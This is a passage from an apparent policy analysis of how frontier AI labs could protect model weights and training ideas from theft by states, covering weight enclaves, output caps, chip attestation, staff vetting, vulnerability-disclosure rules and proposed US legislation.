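The cheapest step is to give an attacker fewer targets. In 2024 RAND urged labs to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and give fewer staff access to them. It judged that labs could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year but had not yet fully done so. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights, because they can send requests through an interface that returns answers and has no function for exporting them.

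Every program that runs near the weights could contain a secret flaw. Leading labs can have up to billions of lines of code, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping nearly all of that code away from the weights. Only systems that must use the weights directly, for example to train or run the model, would sit in a walled-off area called a weight enclave. Staff could not write and run code there interactively, and would have to test and cryptographically sign each program before it entered.

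Experiments would run outside the enclave, where code does not need a full human review. This arrangement leaves an attacker much less to work with, but the software that enforces the list of approved programs could still contain a flaw, and so could the programs themselves.

### A limit on what can leave

Thiergart and colleagues would also cut the lab's most sensitive network off from the internet with what is called an air gap. An attacker with a flaw in a router or a login page could not reach that network over the internet and would need an insider, a supplier or a device that someone carries in. RAND lists access to air-gapped networks among its 38 routes to the weights, so an air gap is a serious obstacle but does not guarantee protection.

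The last line of defence is a cap, built into hardware, on how fast data can leave the enclave. At an illustrative cap of 100 kilobytes a second, copying a five-terabyte model would take about 19 months, even if the attacker controlled every computer inside and no alarm went off. The same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes per token, which is plenty for many kinds of internal research.

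Of all the measures, the cap depends least on software. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. They have not set a specific limit, and each lab would have to choose its own. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which would give an insider a legitimate reason to carry a whole model out of the building. The cap also does not protect small secrets, since a one-megabyte document describing a new training method would cross the same line in ten seconds.

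### Protection inside the chip

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls that computer can then read them. Confidential computing partly addresses this by decrypting data only inside a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND found strong industry support for confidential computing, though it expected labs to find this harder than RAND's other urgent recommendations.

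Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to provide this protection themselves. The chip, rather than its host computer, would control access to its memory, and it would encrypt everything it sent to other chips. It would also have to prove its identity before receiving any data. In this check, called attestation, the chip uses a key the manufacturer built in to sign a record of the software it started with. The sender releases the data only if the record is genuine and shows approved software.

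Current chips offer incomplete protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host computer's main processor, and the commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. They also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data.

All of these protections rest on firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the firmware can switch the other protections off, so they want chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A signature shows who wrote the firmware but not whether it contains mistakes, so an attacker who knows of a secret flaw in genuine firmware could still undo much of the other protection.

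A simpler device might be easier to trust. RAND suggested hardware that would hold the weights and answer requests, as the security modules that protect encryption keys do now. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similar case and adds that such hardware might let countries verify one another's commitments about who holds a model and where it runs.

Products that lock weights to approved hardware are still immature. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard for this, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

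### Staff, suppliers and alarms

Technical barriers do little to stop someone who has authorized access. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting a lab's jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the lab would also interview candidates and their references. It would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and even they could not be there alone.

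Vetting has limits. A company can use only records lawfully open to it, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state. Some American states, including California and Illinois, also restrict how closely an employer can watch its staff. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, presumably passed some vetting and still stole from his employer for about three years.

Requiring two people for each sensitive operation seems a better defense against such an attacker. If each person holds half of a cryptographic key, neither can act alone, and the rule does not depend on an approval program that an intruder might bypass.

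Suppliers need similar checks, because someone who tampers with a chip during manufacture could bypass every other defence. The draft standard would have labs test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, inspect critical parts, for example by X-ray, and place two encryption devices from different makers in series on each link between sites. The second device protects against a secret flaw in the first. It would not help if both used an encryption method with a mathematical weakness like those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

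Monitoring is the remaining defence, and it can still work when the flaw is unknown. Alarms cannot recognise the flaw itself, but they can detect what an intruder does afterwards, such as logging in at odd hours or moving large files. Monitoring tools are software too, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in them may be able to turn them off. Monitoring is most useful combined with a cap on outgoing data, which gives defenders months to notice a theft that might otherwise take hours.

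### The SL5 Standard

The document by Thiergart and colleagues is a first draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded a year earlier, whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from frontier labs. Its acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and Rob Joyce, among others, with a note that those listed do not necessarily endorse all of it.

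The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, with added guidance for AI labs. Of these, 42 come from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and one comes from NIST's guide to supply chain risk. Fourteen of the 43 concern purchasing and suppliers. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation and leaves most ordinary ones to existing government baselines. Labs would have to build rooms to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most secret material, with no wireless devices, almost no windows and shielding against stray radio signals. Chip makers would have to add security features before they finalise a design, so labs would have to request them before then.

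The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This is close to RAND's 2024 estimate that the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take five years. It may still be late, because the draft is meant mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says SL5 will probably not arrive before that point on the default path.

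One weakness is that a lab's own security chief would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval. They also ask whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

### A national programme

Some of these measures may be beyond any private company. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. An earlier IFP proposal, by researchers who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, describes what that could involve. The White House would coordinate a "national AI security sprint" of two to three years across defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies.

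The software work bears most directly on secret flaws. The NSA would help labs audit their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure components automatically. DARPA would also expand its work on formal verification, mathematically proving that a program does what its specification requires. These measures would reduce the number of flaws, whereas the others in this section limit the damage flaws can do. However, a proof covers only what the specification covers, and verifying billions of lines of code is a long way off.

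IFP also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-day exploits and physical break-ins. Commercial testers cannot imitate a state attacker as well as these agencies can. But IFP also wants labs to fix serious weaknesses quickly, so an agency that used a secret flaw in a widely used product would have to either let the maker repair it and lose the flaw, or leave the lab exposed to anyone else who had it.

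IFP's plan for buildings starts with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own these and operate them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. IFP puts the full-scale centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. It gives no breakdown and no figure for the rest of the programme, and the estimate probably includes chips and buildings that any large data centre needs. RAND's top class of attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion, so the defender would spend many times as much. That could still be worthwhile, since the same centres would protect against many attackers for years.

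### The price in research speed

IFP argues that developing these tools does not slow AI progress, because labs would not have to use them straight away. Progress would slow when a lab switched them on. Each enclave has to be in a single building and traffic between enclaves is capped, so labs might no longer be able to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training could continue if couriers carried updates between sites every day, but they call the idea speculative.

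Staff would also lose time in small ways. The lab would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed screening, and researchers would work without phones or video calls in the sensitive rooms. They would also have to wait for code to pass tests before it could access the weights.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much these precautions slow research overall, but a rough calculation shows how much a slowdown could matter. If better methods double the efficiency of training every eight months, as one estimate for 2012 to 2023 found, a lab's training becomes 2.8 times as efficient in a year. A lab whose research ran 20 percent slower would reach only 2.3 times, leaving it almost a fifth behind a rival that took no precautions. If the rival's methods were stolen, though, the thief could gain a year's progress or more at once.

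### Why customers widen the exposure

RAND concluded in 2024 that it was not feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. Customers expect the model to be available at all times, so the lab must keep the weights loaded on computers that accept requests from strangers. As demand grows, the lab needs more of these computers, often from more cloud companies.

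A public service also undermines the cap on outgoing data. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes of text, nearly the size of the model in the earlier example and more than 400 times what the illustrative line could carry. A cap high enough to allow that much legitimate traffic could not keep the weights in. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the final answer, which reduces the flow but not by enough to close that gap.

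They expect the problem to shrink as labs come to earn more from using their best models in-house than from selling access to them. Anthropic already uses one strong model, Model 2, only internally. But labs that serve the public with weights they consider dangerous, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cannot give those weights the best protection.

### Ideas are harder to confine than weights

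A lab's training methods are in some ways as valuable as its weights, but the measures above protect them much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which a thief could obtain what they call algorithmic insights. Six are new to the list, such as coaxing information from a researcher in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and above keep weights off laptops, but a similar rule would be impractical for ideas, which are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads.

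Secret flaws therefore matter less here. The study's 20 experts were most worried about human sources, and they rated several routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, as open even to amateurs. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no one person or computer holds all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how this division becomes stricter across insight security levels (ISLs), which match RAND's five classes of attacker.

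| Level | How the lab divides its secrets | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training and exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for research, and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, and operating systems block access between them | Travel rules, and remote work only from approved fixed places |
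| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one top compartment | No remote work on the insights, and living quarters on site |

For ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs to enforce security rules in hardware at the most critical points instead of trusting software. Labs would also have to give up AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. Even an internal assistant is a risk if it can read the whole codebase, because it may reveal a compartment's secrets to someone outside that compartment.

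The first three levels look achievable for an ordinary company, although ISL3 starts to get in the way of work. The top two would change how a research lab works, because progress in AI often comes from combining ideas from different teams, and strict compartments are meant to prevent that. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were costly and were needed against strong attackers, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth the disruption. Those from traditional cybersecurity tended to question expensive physical measures such as soundproofing, while most from intelligence work considered them essential. The former intelligence staff probably know more about what states can do, but they are used to institutions that can accept working slowly.

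A lab may reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its ideas. Rivals will discover many of those ideas for themselves within months, so the lab could compartmentalize only the few that would stay valuable for years.

### Can weights in daily use stay safe for two years?

One advocate of strict security has defined success as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation fails to steal a model's weights within two years. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously.

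Sceptics think no set of measures can reach those odds for a file that people use every day. They point out that determined states have broken into very well-defended targets. RAND's own examples of such targets include American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. IFP, which supports the SL5 effort, agrees that no existing facility or plan could allow full use of a frontier model while defending it against such an operation.

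Another objection is that companies may adopt weaker protections than they claim. One sceptic, who used to work in formal security assurance, recalls telling organisations what a given level of protection required and then watching them adopt something much weaker under the same name. He sees an early sign of this in RAND's allowance for a few external connections to a network that is supposed to be completely isolated. Anthropic's narrowing of its own ASL-3 standard in 2025 gives this objection some support.

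The best reply is that model weights run to terabytes, so a spy cannot memorise or photograph them like most of the secrets that states have stolen. A cap on outgoing data takes advantage of that size, and intelligence agencies have no equivalent for most of what they guard. The 2026 draft is also stricter than the version that the sceptic criticised, since it bans external connections. But it still allows encrypted links between sites and drives that carry whole models, and a top-priority operation would probably target these.

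If a lab uses a model only in-house, at one or two purpose-built sites, an 80 percent chance of preventing its theft for two years is plausible, though nobody has built and tested such a site. For a model that serves the public, the sceptics seem to have the better case.

Even if a lab reached the goal of an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping its weights safe for two years, it would have a 23 to 43 percent chance of losing them within five years, assuming the risk stayed constant. If a state made three such labs its top priority at once, the chance that at least one lost its weights within two years would be 27 to 49 percent.

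A lab may not need to protect its weights for two years, however. Models that anyone can download have trailed the best ones by about eight months, and a stolen copy is worth much less once a comparable model is free. At the same steady rate, the chance of losing the weights in the first eight months is 3 to 7 percent. The shorter period applies only while the gap stays short, and the gap could grow if American labs found a way to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models.

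## How far do vulnerability rules change the risk of model theft?

Vulnerability rules probably change the risk of model theft only a little at present, because a leading state has easier ways into a frontier lab than a secret software flaw. The rules would matter more for a lab that had closed off those easier routes. Nobody can check this against real thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The argument therefore rests on separate evidence about software flaws and about labs.

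### Why early knowledge could help a thief

A frontier lab runs many of the same operating systems, login products and network devices as other large organisations. A state that learns of a flaw in one of them before the maker has a fix can use it against the lab, which cannot yet patch it. A law that gives a state hundreds of flaws would also help it carry out a theft that requires several of them to get past successive barriers.

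In April 2026 alone, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, according to a ProPublica report republished by Techdirt, and a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to fix them. If Microsoft had been required to report each flaw to a government within 48 hours, that government would have learned of 231 flaws in a single product in a month.

A flaw that lasts only a week may be enough to let an intruder in, but a flaw in an email server or a router may not help the intruder find the weights or move them out.

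### Why it may make little difference

Only one of the nine routes that RAND scored highest for a standard state operation needs a software flaw unknown to the maker. Constantin reported that the head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, said spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. If so, a lab should expect spies to recruit employees and steal passwords as well as exploit secret flaws.

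Leading states kept software flaws secret long before any law required reporting them. Healey and Daniel call the United States one of the earliest and most prolific users of hacking, partly through zero-days. China's hackers began using zero-days years before its reporting rule.

A reporting law therefore adds most to a state that has few other sources of usable flaws. In the earlier illustration, such a law gave a state about 25 usable flaws on any given day. A state whose own researchers maintain a stock of 69 would then have about a third more, while a state with a stock of five would have six times as many. China is much closer to the first case.

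The flaws also have to be in products that the lab uses. Most of the companies known to report under China's rule are Chinese, and American labs probably use few of their products, so many of the reports would be useless against those labs. The exceptions are reports of flaws in free software components that both countries use, such as Log4j, and in the products of foreign suppliers that report.

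### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to show how different routes to stealing a model combine. It assumes that a state has three independent routes and tries all of them.

| | Lab with ordinary defences | Lab that has closed the easier routes |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 10% | 2% |
| Known flaw or stolen credentials | 15% | 2% |
| Unknown flaw | 10% | 10% |
| **At least one succeeds** | **31%** | **14%** |
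| At least one succeeds, if the unknown-flaw chance is halved to 5% | 27% | 9% |

The chance that at least one route works is one minus the chance that all three fail. For the first lab, that is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90), or about 31 percent.

The supply of unknown flaws matters most once a lab has closed the easier routes to theft. Halving the chance of an unknown flaw lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points at the first lab and 5 at the second, which is an eighth of the first lab's risk but more than a third of the second's. At a very careless lab, where the insider route worked 60 percent of the time and the second route 70 percent, the same halving would lower the risk by less than one point.

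Closing those routes lowers the first lab's risk by about 18 points, more than four times the reduction from halving the unknown-flaw chance. A lab can do much of that work itself, without a change in the law.

The assumed halving is also probably more than a change in the rules could achieve. If China repealed its reporting law, the stock of flaws in the earlier illustration would fall by about a quarter, from 94 to 69. If the chance of success fell in proportion, the first lab's risk would fall from 31 to 29 percent and the second's from 14 to 11 percent.

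### What the independence assumption hides

In practice, the routes tend to succeed or fail together, because a lab that is careless about passwords is probably careless about vetting staff too. In the extreme case, where the less likely routes succeed only when the most likely one does, the first lab's risk is 15 percent, the chance that its most likely route succeeds. Halving the chance of theft through an unknown flaw would then leave the first lab's risk the same and reduce the second lab's from 10 percent to 5 percent.

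A thief may instead need several routes in sequence. Suppose that a stolen password gets an intruder into the lab's network half the time, and that the intruder then has a one-in-five chance of holding a secret flaw that gives access to the weights. The combined chance is 10 percent, and halving the supply of flaws halves it. An investigator might attribute the theft to the stolen password, although it could not have succeeded without the flaw.

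A secret flaw can also reopen a route that a lab thought it had closed. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Google confirmed in May 2026 that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication, the second check that many websites require after a password. A lab that relied on the affected product and put its risk from stolen passwords at 2 percent would have underestimated that risk.

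A state that finds the easier routes closed can also spend more on secret flaws, so the 10 percent in the second column would probably rise. This adaptation and the need to combine routes make the supply of flaws more important than the table suggests, while careless labs make it less important. EconoTimes reported that current labs are rated at or just below the third of five security levels. At that level, carelessness seems to have the larger effect.

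The table also treats known and unknown flaws as separate, but disclosing an unknown flaw makes it known. Telling the maker about a flaw helps a lab that installs the patch within days, but a lab that takes months becomes easier to attack in the meantime, because criminals and weaker states can study the patch to find the flaw.

### When a government leaves its own labs exposed

An American agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves American labs exposed to any rival that also finds it, and the agency may be the only party in the United States that could have warned them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has a 13 percent chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, that a given lab has a 50 percent chance of running the affected product, and that the rival could use the flaw to steal a model one time in ten. The risk to that lab is about 0.65 percent a year. If the government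 held twenty such flaws, the risk would be about 12 percent. The American equities board decides on flaws one at a time, so each decision to keep one secret would seem to add little risk.

The board's questions may also lead it to undervalue flaws in AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, networks and software that labs use to train and run models. The board considers how widely people use a product. Software that manages thousands of AI chips may have few customers, so a flaw in it would seem minor, even though those customers include the companies with the most valuable models. The board also considers how much damage an attacker could do, which should correct for this, but only if its members, all government officials, know what the labs run.

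Keeping a flaw secret can also protect the labs. If the NSA uses it to read a foreign intelligence service's messages, it may learn that the service has penetrated a lab or is recruiting someone there. Disclosing the flaw would end that access and might leave the lab with no warning. Outsiders cannot know how often this happens, and the agencies that could tell them have a stake in the answer.

The United States takes a larger risk than China when it leaves a widely used product unrepaired, because it is home to most of the strongest closed models. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so rivals have less reason to break in to steal them.

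MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* reports that 35 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, on 13 May 2026. They asked for rules on which AI-discovered flaws should stay within government and, separately, for plans to deal with model theft. In MeriTalk's account, they did not ask whether keeping more flaws within government would make theft easier.

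### Disclosure by default for AI infrastructure

One remedy would be to require the government to disclose any flaw in AI infrastructure unless it meets a stricter test than the ordinary one. No one seems to have publicly advocated this yet. Healey and Daniel want changes to how the United States keeps flaws secret, and Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) calls for an updated equities process, but neither proposal singles out AI infrastructure.

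The closest proposal is a bill that Senator Mark Warner unveiled in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the agencies in the equities process 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle "artificial intelligence security vulnerabilities", which include weaknesses that allow model theft. If it could not, and the public interest justified reviewing such flaws, the agencies would have 30 more days to set up a suitable procedure. The Director of National Intelligence would also have to report whether outside hackers' use of AI to find flaws "materially alters the equity of disclosure".

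Warner's bill calls for a review but does not prescribe its outcome. It also defines these vulnerabilities as weaknesses in an AI system, which may not cover a flaw in a router or operating system that a lab uses. A thief would be at least as likely to exploit that kind of flaw as a weakness in the AI system itself.

The main difficulty with a default of disclosure is defining AI infrastructure. If the term included everything a lab runs, the rule would cover Linux, Windows and most network equipment, and the government would have to disclose much of its stock of vulnerabilities. If it included only specialised AI software, the rule would miss many of the flaws that attackers could use to get in. Chinese AI companies also use some of the same products, so by disclosing flaws in them the United States could lose its ability to monitor the programmes it most wants to watch.

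A narrow version still seems worthwhile. It could cover specialised AI software and any product that a frontier lab has told the government stands between the internet and its weights. The list of products would have to stay secret, because a foreign intelligence service could use it as a guide to the labs' defences. The agencies would lose some access to foreign targets, but probably not much, since most of their targets are not AI companies.

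### Secret warnings to labs

A government could keep a flaw secret and privately tell the labs how to protect themselves. The equities charter already allows it to give protective advice to selected organisations, and several recent measures would make contact between intelligence agencies and labs more regular.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the yearly defence act, Congress ordered the NSA in December 2025 to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA may share it in classified or unclassified form, and outside organisations can choose whether to help write it. A separate proposal, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, describes a security "playbook" that has an open part for developers and may include a classified annex.

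Warner's bill would go further by creating a pilot programme of at least three years in which the NSA shared intelligence with AI company staff who hold security clearances. Only companies that supply federal agencies could take part. The bill lists the information to be shared, including signs that a foreign group has broken into a company's network. The list does not mention software flaws that American agencies are keeping for themselves, though a catch-all item might include them.

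*The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, calls for stronger channels for sharing information. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information on AI threats and said agencies should prioritise telling companies about AI vulnerabilities.

CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* supports sharing intelligence but acknowledges that some is too sensitive to pass on because it could reveal classified sources or methods. This problem is worse for secret software flaws than for most intelligence. A warning vague enough to protect the flaw, such as advice to watch network devices closely, would give a competent lab little new information, while a precise warning would reveal the flaw to everyone who reads it. A foreign intelligence service could also learn something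 just by seeing a lab suddenly remove a product.

Warnings also protect only those who receive them. A hospital running the same product would stay exposed, and so might the lab's own cloud provider. Warnings make most sense as a stopgap when an agency learns that a rival has found the flaw too. The flaw is then dangerous to the lab, and the agency should usually tell the product's maker as well.

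### Binding security standards

If the worked example is roughly right, security standards for the labs would reduce the risk of theft more than either of the previous ideas, because they address insiders, passwords and slow patching as well as unknown flaws. They would also cover the developers that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, have made no public commitment on the security of their weights.

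The United States has the beginnings of a binding security standard. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for companies that develop or host the AI systems it buys. The requirements cover model weights, source code and training methods. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

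The standard applies only to systems that the department acquires. It would not cover a model that a lab uses internally and never sells, as Anthropic does with Model 2, unless the lab had used it to build a model the department bought. Some of the models most worth stealing could therefore have the weakest legal protection.

The usual objection to stricter security is that it slows development, and in the section Congress directs the department to weigh slower development against the security benefits. That is a good reason to be sparing with the most expensive measures, such as the sealed buildings in the SL5 Standard. It is a weaker objection to closing the easier routes to theft, since a lab can require two people to approve sensitive access, or patch within days, without rebuilding its data centres.

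A badly designed mandate could also increase the risk. Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill would not require a company to fix anything the NSA found. The analysis also advises developers to prepare for the secure transfer of model files, which suggests that the NSA would hold a copy. That copy would be another target for thieves, and the NSA has lost secrets before. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

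### Agreements between states

Governments could also promise not to steal one another's models. In 2015 the United States and China made a similar promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking to benefit their own companies, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

A promise not to steal model weights would be even harder to check, because the victim may never notice the theft. A victim that did notice would have to show who was responsible, and might have to reveal its own spying to do so. A limit on keeping software flaws secret would also be hard to check, because governments could not count the flaws that others held.

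Researchers have given more thought to agreements that limit what states do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few known places so that inspectors can monitor its use. The weights would need very strong protection, which another country would have to be able to confirm. The weight-holding hardware that *AI Security Priorities* recommends studying might eventually make it possible to prove that the weights are protected.

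Letting a rival inspect a lab's defences could help the rival plan a theft. And a lab that could prove to a foreign government that its weights were beyond reach would no longer depend much on that government's promise not to take them. An agreement could still serve other purposes, such as limiting dangerous training runs, but it cannot replace the security work it would need to function.
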